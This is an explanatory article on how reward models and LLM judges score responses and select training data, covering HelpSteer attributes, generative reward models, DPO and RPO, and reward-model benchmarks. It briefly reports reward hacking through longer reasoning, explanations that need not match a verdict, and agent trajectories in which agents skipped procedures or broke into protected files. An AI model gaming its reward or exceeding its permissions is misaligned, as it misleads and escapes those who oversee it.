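HelpSteer2 contains 10,681 prompts with two responses each, or 21,362 rated responses. More than 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared. NVIDIA kept only the users' messages. It grouped similar prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly from them, with extra weight on the most complex prompts. About 29% of the examples continue a longer conversation.

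NVIDIA's models wrote 86% of the responses, Mixtral wrote 8%, and people wrote 6%. The two responses to a prompt always came from different sources. About 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through the data company Scale AI, rated the responses. The annotators were not expected to know other languages or programming, so NVIDIA removed prompts that were not in English or that contained code. A reward model trained on this data therefore learns nothing directly about what people value in code or in other languages, and its scores there depend on how well it generalizes.

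At least three annotators rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it, and NVIDIA kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most. NVIDIA dropped any prompt where the remaining helpfulness ratings for either response still differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the examples. Scale AI also reviewed the work and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. In total, NVIDIA and Scale AI discarded about half of the annotations they collected.

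### Do the five scores measure five qualities?

*HelpSteer2* gives enough statistics to check this. Agreement in the table below is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. NVIDIA weighted each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of 4 points counts 16 times as much as a gap of 1. A correlation is 1 when two ratings rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

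| Attribute | Mean rating | Agreement at first | Agreement in final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 0.47 | 0.79 | – |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Some of the final agreement of 0.79 on helpfulness comes from selection. NVIDIA clarified its guidelines during the project, which should make people agree more. But it also kept the ratings that agreed most and threw out the examples where people still disagreed, which raises the figure even if no annotator changes their mind. Wang and colleagues report that agreement on the annotators' choices between responses also rose, from 0.49 to 0.84, when they dropped outlying answers and disputed examples. This filtering removes careless work, but it also removes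 prompts on which thoughtful people disagree. The reward model therefore learns mostly from cases where quality is relatively obvious, and there is less reason to trust it on the others.

Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of about 0.94, so correctness alone accounts for 89% of the variation in helpfulness. Annotators disagree enough about each attribute that two ratings of exactly the same quality would hardly correlate more strongly. In the original dataset the correlation was 0.85, and Wang and colleagues found that all four other attributes together explained 73% of the variation in helpfulness. Their 2024 paper explains the change by saying that newer models nearly always write coherently, so factual errors now account for more of the difference between good and bad responses. Annotators may also carry over their impression from one rating to the next, since the same person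 gives both.

Coherence ratings are too similar to do much to rank responses. Their mean is 3.64 out of 4, so most responses must have received a 3 or a 4. The narrow range also accounts for some of the low agreement, since kappa tends to fall when almost all the ratings are the same. A coherence score can still identify the rare response that contradicts itself or stops making sense halfway through, but it won't reliably separate two competent ones.

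Complexity and verbosity seem to be distinct from helpfulness, since they hardly correlate with it. But they describe style, so a higher rating isn't better or worse in itself, and annotators agreed only moderately on them. Their main use may be to help the reward model separate length from quality, which Wang and colleagues give as one reason for training on all five attributes.

A developer who filters with these scores is therefore mostly filtering on one quality, roughly whether the response does what the user asked without errors. The other attributes add a weak check for incoherence and two controls for style. In a direct test, training on all five attributes instead of helpfulness alone didn't improve the ranking. A model that Wang and colleagues trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0% on RewardBench, slightly higher than the 92.4% for one trained on all five.

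However, correlated qualities can still contain separate information. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people stated which attributes of AI responses mattered to them and rated models. Other participants' ratings of the models on seven attributes were strongly correlated. After the researchers removed the general impression of quality that these ratings shared, people who cared about an attribute still gave relatively higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it. This relationship disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched each stated priority with the wrong attribute.

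Those attribute ratings described whole models and were averaged over many participants. The score for a single response is much noisier. The relationship also disappeared when the researchers replaced people's ratings with proxies taken from the text, so the way an attribute is measured can matter as much as the choice of attribute.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) treats the correlation as an advantage. The paper describes a reward model in which one output predicts overall preference and others predict attributes, all from the same hidden state. Its theory assumes that a better response is usually better on several attributes at once, so training either kind of output can improve the other.

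### Combining the scores into one number

To rank responses, a developer has to turn the five scores into one. For the reward model that it built on Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, NVIDIA published this formula:

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

Suppose the model rates two responses to the same prompt as follows. The ratings are invented, but the weights are the published ones.

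| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 2.34 + 2.56 + 1.755 = 6.66 |
| Response B | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.08 + 2.96 + 1.71 = 6.75 |

Response B scores about 0.1 points higher than A on a scale that runs to 7.6, even though A has the higher rating for helpfulness, the attribute that annotators used for overall quality. B gains 0.40 points from its 0.5 lead in correctness, while A gains 0.26 from its 0.4 lead in helpfulness and 0.045 from its slightly better coherence.

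Coherence usually affects the score less than you might expect from its weight of 0.45, because it varies so little. In the human ratings, the standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) is about 1.8 points for the helpfulness and correctness terms together, and about 0.3 for the coherence term.

Wang and colleagues found the weights by searching for the values that best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts, so the higher weight on correctness does not reflect a judgment that it matters more than helpfulness. To measure accuracy on that benchmark, they used a longer formula that also adds 0.55 × complexity and subtracts 0.4 × verbosity.

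For the larger Nemotron-4 340B reward model, NVIDIA recommends weights of 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.74 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. Helpfulness has less than half the weight it has in the 70B formula. This probably matters less than it seems, because when two ratings are almost interchangeable, a search can shift weight between them with little effect on the ranking, so the exact split is close to arbitrary.

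The choice of formula can still reverse close decisions. With the 340B weights and equal complexity and verbosity, B would beat A by 0.2 points. If B's verbosity were instead 2.0 and A's 1.2, B would lose 0.26 points relative to A and come second.

A fixed formula also gives each quality the same weight for every prompt, although correctness matters more in an answer about drug doses than in a limerick. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that which qualities matter, and how much, depends on the prompt and the two responses being compared. Ideally, a quality would have a weight near 1 in comparisons where it matters and near 0 where it is irrelevant.

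Some reward models adjust the weights for each prompt. ArmoRM, released in 2024, predicts 19 attributes drawn from several datasets and uses a small additional network to choose their weights. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) instead scores every response on five standard criteria and takes a plain average. That makes it easy to see why a response won, but the weights can't change to suit the prompt.

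### Reward models that write out their reasoning

A generative reward model writes an assessment of a response before giving its verdict. It works much like an LLM judge, except that developers train it specifically for judging. In its assessment, it can generate criteria suited to the prompt, list the user's requirements or check a calculation. An ordinary reward model has to produce its score immediately after processing the response.

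Early results were disappointing. In 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference* trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reproduce annotators' written reasons and then name the better response. The model scored 88.1% on RewardBench, but 90.0% when it was trained only to name the winner. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored higher still. The paper suggests that the task may be harder because the model has to evaluate both responses and then compare them. It also cautions that the training set had only about 6,600 examples.

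A year later the approach worked better, with more data and a different training method. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The data covers general requests, science, 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages, and annotators needed relevant qualifications for the specialist material. They chose between two responses and gave a reason in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use language models. After filtering, agreement was 0.89.

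Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of teaching the model to imitate written reasons. The model wrote its own critique, and training rewarded it according to the scores it reached. An ordinary chat model failed at this, so they switched to one that already reasoned before answering. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark than RewardBench, the best generative model scored 84.2% and the best Bradley-Terry model scored 82.4%. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, the best generative score was 75.1% and the best Bradley-Terry score was 73.7%. Averaging 32 separate assessments raised the generative scores to 85.5% on RM-Bench and 78.6% on JudgeBench.

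These comparisons don't isolate the effect of writing a critique, because the two kinds of reward model started from different language models. The generative design did perform better with mixed training data. When the researchers used the whole dataset, the Bradley-Terry model's score on RM-Bench fell to 78.5%, while the generative model's score reached 82.7%.

For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a much larger generative reward model, starting from a 235-billion-parameter reasoning model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The reward model reads the conversation, the user's latest request and two candidate responses. It reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each response, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives the pair a ranking from 1 to 6, where 1 means that the first response is far better and 6 means that the second is.

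The training reward is highest when these three numbers match the human labels:

*R* = −10 × (1 if the format is wrong, otherwise 0) − |error in score 1| − |error in score 2| − |error in ranking|.

Suppose people scored two responses 4 and 2, with a ranking of 2. If the model scores them 3 and 2, with a ranking of 3, it is off by 1 in the first score and by 1 in the ranking, so its reward is −2. A perfect answer gets 0. The reward does not depend on the quality of the written reasoning, so the model can develop whatever reasoning leads to accurate scores, and its explanation doesn't have to be the real reason for its verdict.

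NVIDIA then used this model to score 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranged the responses in a circle and compared each one only with its neighbors, which takes 16. Each response appeared in two comparisons, once as the first response and once as the second to offset position bias, and its reward was the average of its two scores. If both responses in a comparison had the same helpfulness score, the ranking broke the tie. For instance, if both received 4 and the ranking was 3, slightly in favor of the first, the scores became 4.5 and 3.5.

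According to NVIDIA, the main advantages of generative reward models are that they generalize better than Bradley-Terry models and reduce reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without giving better answers. NVIDIA bases both claims on earlier research, and the Nemotron 3 Nano report doesn't compare the two types directly. During training, the models' reasoning grew longer and longer, although the reward model saw only the final answers. NVIDIA doesn't regard this as reward hacking, since the extra reasoning helped earn better scores, but it had to add a separate reward for brevity.

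More reasoning doesn't always make a reward model a better judge. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of extending a critique, using both questions of taste and questions with a correct answer. In the broad version, the reward model assessed the responses against many criteria. In the deep version, it first solved the task itself, then checked the responses against its solution.

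Compared with ordinary critiques, broad critiques raised accuracy on questions of taste from 68.2% to 69.3% but lowered it on questions with a correct answer from 72.2% to 70.2%. Deep critiques had the reverse effect, lowering accuracy on questions of taste to 65.9% and raising it on questions with a correct answer to 72.8%. In one example, the wrong answer to a chemistry question discussed every option at length. The broad critique rewarded that thoroughness, while the deep critique worked through the problem and found the mistake. In another example, a user wrote in Japanese and one response was in English. The broad critique caught the mismatch, but the deep critique concentrated on the historical facts and missed it.

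After training on a mixture of both kinds of critique, followed by reinforcement learning, the reward model scored 72.6% on taste and 78.7% on correctness. It used the more suitable style 73% of the time before reinforcement learning and 95% after, although the researchers rewarded it only for correct verdicts. It averaged 79.4% over five benchmarks, compared with 76.5% for a leading Bradley-Terry model of the same size, which scored higher on two of the five.

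Zhang and colleagues' model writes about 730 tokens for each comparison, whereas an ordinary reward model needs the equivalent of one token per response. NVIDIA's paper *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that generative reward models need more than 100 times as much computing per judgment and describes them as much less practical for reinforcement learning. Later the same year, NVIDIA used one in reinforcement learning for Nemotron 3 Nano, but it needed 16 written judgments for every prompt, even with the circular arrangement.

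## How are scores turned into a training set?

Once every response has a score, the developer needs a rule for deciding which ones to train on. Four rules are common:

- An absolute threshold keeps every response that scores at least a fixed number.
- Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring of N responses to each prompt, usually as an SFT example.
- Highest against lowest turns the best and worst responses to each prompt into a preference pair.
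- A top fraction pools the responses to all prompts and keeps, say, the best quarter.

### Eight responses, four training sets

In a made-up example, a generator writes four responses to each of two prompts, and a reward model scores them from 0 to 4. Prompt A, the easier one, asks for a polite way to decline an invitation, and its responses score 3.8, 3.7, 3.6 and 3.1. Prompt B asks why a spreadsheet formula returns an error, and its responses score 3.2, 2.6, 2.4 and 0.9.

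| Rule | Kept from prompt A | Kept from prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 3.0 | 3.8, 3.7, 3.6, 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Best-of-4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Highest against lowest | 3.8 (chosen), 3.1 (rejected) | 3.2 (chosen), 0.9 (rejected) |
| Top quarter | 3.8, 3.7 | none |

The threshold keeps four ways to decline an invitation and one answer about the spreadsheet. The top-quarter rule keeps no answers about the spreadsheet. On a large pool, both rules shift the training set toward easy prompts, because responses to easy prompts get high scores. Best-of-4 preserves the mix of prompts, but it would keep the highest-scoring answer about the spreadsheet even if all four were wrong.

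Best-of-N and highest against lowest only compare responses to the same prompt, so the scores only have to put those responses in the right order. A threshold and a top fraction compare responses to different prompts, which is a problem with Bradley-Terry reward models because their scores can include an arbitrary offset for each prompt. If such a model added 2 points to every answer about the spreadsheet, the threshold would keep seven responses instead of five, and the top quarter would be two spreadsheet answers instead of two invitations. Best-of-N and highest against lowest would still select the same data.

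A threshold is the most demanding rule because it depends on the absolute value of each score. If a new version of the reward model scored everything 1 point lower, a threshold of 3.0 would keep none of the eight responses, while the top quarter would not change. Regression reward models are better suited to thresholds because their training data defines each point on the scale.

NVIDIA used a reward model of this kind, Nemotron-4 340B Reward, to drop synthetic conversations that scored below a threshold. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* calls the threshold "predetermined" but gives no number, so other developers can copy the method without knowing how strict the filter was.

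### Verifier, judge, reward model

According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, NVIDIA had several ways to decide which response in a preference pair was better, and gave priority to an answer key or a verifier when the prompt had one. A correct response became the chosen one and an incorrect response the rejected one, regardless of how well either was written. This covered problems from the training portions of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and prompts with format requirements that a Python program could check.

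A verifier of this kind only passes or fails a response, so it can't rank responses that all pass. It also can't judge an essay or a piece of advice. For prompts without an objective answer, NVIDIA first used an LLM judge, running it twice on each pair of responses and swapping their order the second time.

NVIDIA later replaced the judge with its own reward model, which was more accurate on RewardBench, especially when the two responses were close in quality. To compare four responses, the reward model produces four scores, while a judge has to make 12 judgments, two for each of the six pairs. The difference between two scores also estimates how much better one response is, whereas the judge only picked a winner.

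NVIDIA took the responses from several intermediate versions of its models, chosen at random, to vary the pairs. It also made harder pairs by sampling several responses from its best model at the time.

### Using the size of the gap

The simplest use of the gap between two scores is to discard pairs where it is small, since a slight difference may be noise. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe a pipeline that does this for a family of open Japanese models. For each prompt, they sampled four responses from the model they were about to train. An LLM judge scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 10. They paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest and kept the pair only if

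- the better response scored above 6,
- the gap was at least 2 points, and
- neither response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

The minimum score excludes pairs in which a bad answer beats a terrible one by a large gap. The length limit keeps the student from simply learning that longer answers are better. For safety prompts, which the judge scored from 1 to 5, the better response had to score above 3 and beat the other by at least 1 point. The process left 154,561 pairs for the smaller of two models. One large source of mathematics problems, Nemotron-Math-v2, contributed only 874 pairs at the highest reasoning effort, compared with 5,000 at each of the two lower settings. This is probably because four careful solutions to the same problem seldom differ by 2 points, although a length limit may also have removed some pairs.

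A filter still treats all the remaining pairs alike. So does direct preference optimization (DPO), the usual method for training on them. For a response *y* to a prompt *x*, DPO computes an implicit score,

*s*(*y*) = *β* × log[π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)],

where π is the probability that the student gives the response, π_ref is the probability under the frozen copy from before preference tuning, and *β* is a constant that the developer sets. The implicit score is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. DPO then applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the implicit scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss gets smaller as the gap between them widens, but it never reaches zero, so DPO always has a reason to widen the gap further.

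This is a problem when the rejected response is good. In the invented example, the rejected way to decline the invitation scores 3.1, almost as much as the chosen answer about the spreadsheet. DPO would still lower its probability as strongly as that of the answer that scored 0.9. NVIDIA saw this in its preference data, where some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* describes the result as "unlearning" high-quality responses.

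NVIDIA's solution was Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), which gives the implicit gap a target. For a chosen response *c* and a rejected response *l*, the loss is

*L* = *D*[*s*(*c*) − *s*(*l*) ‖ *η* × (*r*(*x*, *c*) − *r*(*x*, *l*))],

where *r* is the reward model's score and *η* is a constant that converts the reward gap to the scale of the implicit scores. NVIDIA set it to 1. *D* measures the distance between the implicit gap, *a*, and the target, *b*:

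*D*[*a* ‖ *b*] = σ(*b*) log[σ(*b*) / σ(*a*)] + (1 − σ(*b*)) log[(1 − σ(*b*)) / (1 − σ(*a*))].

As before, σ turns a gap into the probability that the better response wins. *D* is zero only when the two gaps are equal. Training widens the implicit gap if it is too small and narrows it if it is too large.

The strength of the push is the slope of the loss, which is σ(*b*) − σ(*a*) for RPO and 1 − σ(*a*) for DPO. At the start of training, the student and the frozen copy are identical, so *a* is 0 and DPO pushes every pair apart with a strength of 0.5. RPO pushes the two spreadsheet answers apart with a strength of 0.41, because their reward gap is 2.3, and the two invitations with a strength of 0.17, because theirs is 0.7. Once the implicit gap for the invitations reaches 0.7, RPO stops pushing them apart, while DPO still pushes with a strength of 0.33. DPO is the case of RPO in which every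 reward gap is infinite.

RPO compares scores only within a prompt, so an arbitrary constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels out. But it relies more heavily on the reward model than DPO, because an exaggerated gap between two scores gives the student the wrong target even when the responses are in the right order. An error affects DPO only if it reverses that order.

NVIDIA used both methods, starting with DPO on 160,000 pairs. During DPO training, the probability of both responses kept falling, even when the chosen one was good. This can happen because the loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, so it improves as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. To counteract this, NVIDIA added a small SFT loss that rewards the student for reproducing the chosen response. That made the quality of the chosen responses more important,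 so where there was no answer key, NVIDIA used the reward model to select pairs whose chosen response was good.

Three rounds of RPO followed, using 300,000 pairs, a looser filter on the chosen responses and a smaller SFT loss. Each round started from the previous round's model and used it as the new frozen copy. On IFEval, the test of format instructions, the model met every requirement on 61.7% of prompts after DPO and 78.2% after the first round of RPO. The dataset changed at the same time as the loss, so this increase doesn't isolate the effect of switching from DPO to RPO.

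### Pairs without scores

A developer who mainly wants a large gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses may not need to score them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes preference pairs built by a fixed rule. For each of 200,000 prompts, the chosen response came from Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and the rejected one came from Qwen3-0.6B, a model in the same family that is about 50 times smaller. The developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better and didn't check individual pairs with a judge. They removed unsuitable chosen responses but didn't filter the rejected ones, since a wrong answer can still provide a useful contrast.

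This rule is based on an idea called delta learning, which holds that the difference between two responses matters more than the quality of either. The developers had found that further SFT on Qwen3-32B's responses made their model worse, but that such responses became useful when paired with much weaker ones. They also had a practical reason not to use a judge-based pipeline, which usually compares responses from many models, because few open models at the time showed their reasoning.

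Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a fixed pair of models gives the student a shortcut. Suppose that the larger model uses headings in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. If someone had to guess which response was chosen from the headings alone, their accuracy would be

1/2 + 1/2 × |0.8 − 0.3| = 75%.

The student can therefore satisfy much of the training objective by learning to write headings. More data doesn't help, because every pair has the same bias. The shortcut can also be stronger within a subject than in the dataset as a whole. If the larger model uses more headings in mathematics and fewer in code, the differences may cancel on average, but the student can easily distinguish the two subjects and learn a different use of headings for each.

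Curci and colleagues took a dataset in which an LLM judge had ranked responses from many models, kept the prompts, and replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of models. Training on the original data raised a small Olmo model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 on average across several pairs. Using more generators without a judge recovered part of the difference for most of the models they tested, so at least some of the benefit seems to come from variety rather than judging.

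These results don't rule out the Olmo 3 method, since Curci's group trained older chat models rather than a reasoning model. But the Olmo 3 developers didn't rely on model size alone for their chat model. Its preference data contained 125,000 pairs chosen by model size, 125,000 chosen by a GPT judge and 10,000 longer conversations, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). *Olmo 3* reports that the two main kinds of pairs complemented each other.

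Sampling both responses from the same model, as the LLM-jp-4 pipeline does, avoids this shortcut. Headings are then equally likely in either response before selection, and the formula gives 50%. A judge that gives higher scores to responses with headings can still reintroduce the bias during selection.

### Selection in the pipelines of 2026

Recent pipelines still use verifiers where possible. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA generated several candidates for each CUDA kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. It rejected candidates that didn't compile or computed wrong results, then kept the fastest of the rest. This is best-of-N with running time in place of a reward score.

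Some developers also still use a model to pick the best of N responses. For chat data, NVIDIA sampled several responses from GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and a generative reward model picked the best one. For financial questions in Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA sampled five answers and had a larger model choose among them based on whether the numbers, method and logic were right. A smaller model then removed questions that still lacked a complete answer, and 366,243 examples remained after some further cleaning.

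NVIDIA sometimes used agreement among answers instead of an answer key. For questions about very long documents, it generated eight attempts, found the answer that most of them reached and kept the attempt with the shortest reasoning. This reduces the need for human checking, but if the model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, that mistake becomes the reference answer.

**Thresholds.** For SFT data, Liu and colleagues had an LLM judge rate accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality from 1 to 5, and kept only responses with a 5 on all five. Even combined with two other filters, this threshold kept 64%, 81% and 90% of one set of science examples at low, medium and high reasoning effort, so the judge must have given most of them perfect ratings. In mathematics, where mistakes are easier to identify, the figures were 54%, 72% and 63%.

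NVIDIA translated English web text into Indian languages for training Nemotron 3.5 Super, and it published the threshold it used to filter the translations. A model compared each translation with the original and scored it from 0 to 100. NVIDIA kept translations that scored at least 75. The model rewrote the others to fix the errors it had found, and NVIDIA kept the rewritten versions that passed a second check. This pipeline covered 12 languages. For 10 others with less available text, NVIDIA set a separate threshold for each language, which makes sense if the same score can reflect different translation quality in different languages.

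In both pipelines, the same model wrote and judged the text. NVIDIA acknowledges that such a model may favor its own translations.

**Trajectory checks.** Developers look at how an agent worked as well as at the result. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes training data for an agent that delegates parts of a task to other agents and decides which files and tools each may use. An LLM judge checked whether the final product was correct, whether the agents had stayed within their permissions and really followed the intended procedure, and whether the process looked natural. A trajectory had to pass every check, and 2,871 of 4,413 did. The most common problem was an incorrect or incomplete product, in 895 cases. The judge also found 431 cases in which the agents hadn't really carried out the procedure and 129 in which they had broken into protected files.

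GLM-5.2 both generated and judged the trajectories. On a random sample of 100, it agreed with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on the overall decision 91% of the time. Two judges that each passed 65% of trajectories at random would agree about 55% of the time, so 91% is good agreement, but it doesn't show how often both judges were wrong.

**Difficulty.** Many pipelines also select the tasks themselves, by having a model attempt each one several times. For Nemotron 3 Super's customer-service data, NVIDIA dropped scenarios that the agent always or never completed in 16 runs. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of dropping a scenario is

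*p*^16 + (1 − *p*)^16.

The rule has an 85% chance of removing a scenario that the agent completes 99% of the time. The chance falls to 19% at a 90% completion rate and close to zero at 50%, so the rule mostly removes scenarios that the agent almost always completes or almost always fails.

In reinforcement learning there is a mathematical reason to do this. A common algorithm compares the reward for each attempt with the average for all attempts at the same task, and makes the better ones more likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. *Olmo 3* removes such groups during training and samples new ones to keep the batches full. Before reinforcement learning starts, NVIDIA drops the prompts that the model answers correctly every time after SFT, and orders the rest by difficulty. A prompt can be useful at one point in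 training and useless later, depending on whether the model's attempts at it earn different rewards.

### What became of the five attributes

NVIDIA replaced the reward model that predicted the five HelpSteer attributes with generative reward models, and none of these 2026 pipelines uses those attributes to select data. NVIDIA trained the generative reward model for Nemotron 3 Super partly on HelpSteer3, whose annotators compared responses instead of rating five qualities. It also designed the model to follow written principles, so NVIDIA can specify what the model should reward on a sensitive subject, such as safety, without collecting new ratings.

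Some developers still score several qualities separately. *LLM-jp-4* uses ratings similar to the HelpSteer list, with accuracy in place of correctness and detail in place of verbosity. But the ratings come from a prompted judge instead of a trained reward model, and a response has to get full marks on every quality. For a chat-focused model used in training Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA went back from a single overall score to the average of separate scores, one for each item in a written rubric. It uses that average for reinforcement learning rather than to select a fixed dataset.

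## How often do reward models rank responses wrongly?

A reward model's error rate depends heavily on which responses it compares. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest reward models of the past two years, fails to pick the one good response out of four on about 16% of the prompts in a standard test. On pairs that researchers selected because the worse response looks better, it is wrong 39% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

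### How the tests work

Testing how well a reward model ranks responses requires pairs of responses where the better one is known. *RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in March 2024, consists of trios of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The rejected response often has a small but verifiable flaw, such as a bug or a wrong fact. A reward model gets a trio right if it scores the chosen response higher, so random scores would be right half the time. The main set has 2,985 trios in four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), and the overall score is the average of the four accuracies.

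In June 2024, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B reward model led RewardBench with 92.0%. On the hard chat subset it scored 87%, while the LLM judge that NVIDIA compared it with scored 54%, hardly better than chance. That gap reflects the judge's weakness as much as the reward model's strength. In the comparison Wang and colleagues published at the time, GPT-4o scored 70% on the same subset and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81%.

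Reward models were scoring above 90% on RewardBench, which left little room to separate good models from better ones. Developers could also tune their models to it, as NVIDIA did with its attribute weights. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unpublished prompts from people's conversations with chatbots. Most prompts have one good response and three bad ones, so a random choice is right 25% of the time. The table compares the best reward model in the paper with a strong LLM judge.

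| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the bad responses | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, some of them subtle | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong answers | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Safety | 450 | They handle a sensitive request wrongly | 96.7% | 88.1% |
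| Focus | 495 | They drift off the topic of the prompt | 98.4% | 80.5% |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to a question with several right ones | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| Average | | | 84.1% | 79.5% |

The ties domain has its own scoring rule. For a prompt with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers.

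The lowest score is on precise instructions, where Malik and colleagues used programs to decide which responses were correct. A developer who has such a program doesn't need a reward model to judge those responses.

Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, but this doesn't mean that they made that many more mistakes per comparison. A reward model that ranks 92% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, would place the good response above all three bad ones only 0.92³ = 78% of the time. The newer format alone could therefore account for a drop of 14 points. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports both measures for the Skywork model, which ranked 95.0% of RewardBench 2 pairs correctly but got only 87.6% of whole prompts right. (The second figure is higher than 84.1% probably because it averages over prompts. The official score gives the 160 precise-instruction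 prompts as much weight as the 495 focus prompts.)

### The record in 2026

The Skywork model has 8 billion parameters, about a fortieth as many as NVIDIA's 2024 leader. It still led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for bias.

*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reached 85.0% in June by giving a general model, Qwen3.5-27B, a written procedure for judging and a library of rubrics, checklists and checking tools to consult when needed. The score rose to 86.0% when the library also held material specific to each prompt. As a plain judge, the same model scored 81.1%, and pasting the library into its prompt lowered its average over three benchmarks from 83.9% to 81.0%, so the benefit came from consulting relevant material when it was needed.

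Recent benchmarks focus on cases where a response's appearance conflicts with its quality. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses with misleading surface features, along with criteria that experts wrote for each prompt. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on these pairs. The Skywork model scored 61.0%, and GPT-5.4, used as a judge, scored 61.1%. GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker judge, scored 55.2% on its own, 59.0% with criteria it wrote itself, and 83.1% with the experts' criteria. It could evidently check a response against a criterion but couldn't identify which criteria mattered. *Support Vector Rubrics* also extracted criteria from human preference pairs, and with these the same judge scored 82.8%, almost as high as with the experts' criteria.

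Reward models are especially bad at ranking several responses by how well each follows detailed instructions. Chen and colleagues report results from IF-RewardBench, which uses Kendall's rank correlation (1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one). The Skywork model scored 0.133, which corresponds to ordering about 57% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties. Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.513, or about 76%.

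A model that ranks chat responses well may still misjudge agents. *OSReward* (2026) tests whether models can tell if an agent has completed a task on a computer. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time, just under the 90% that the paper treats as a common working minimum for training. The weakest models' accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower.

NVIDIA's 2024 finding that a reward model is far better than an LLM judge therefore no longer holds as a general rule. The Skywork model leads plain LLM judges by about 3 points on RewardBench 2, is level with GPT-5.4 on RubricBench, and trails Gemini-3-Flash by a wide margin on detailed instructions. Its main remaining advantage is its lower cost.

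### Length and formatting

Reward models can learn to favor formatting as well as length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks among the features that can raise a score.

RM-Bench measures how much style affects accuracy. It pairs correct and incorrect answers to the same question in several styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. In the easy setting, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. In the normal setting the styles match, and in the hard setting, as *BiasReducer* (2026) explains, the correct answer is the plainer one. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same in all three. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives these results:

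| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 79.4% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The older Skywork model is worse than chance in the hard setting, so an elaborate wrong answer usually beat a plain correct one.

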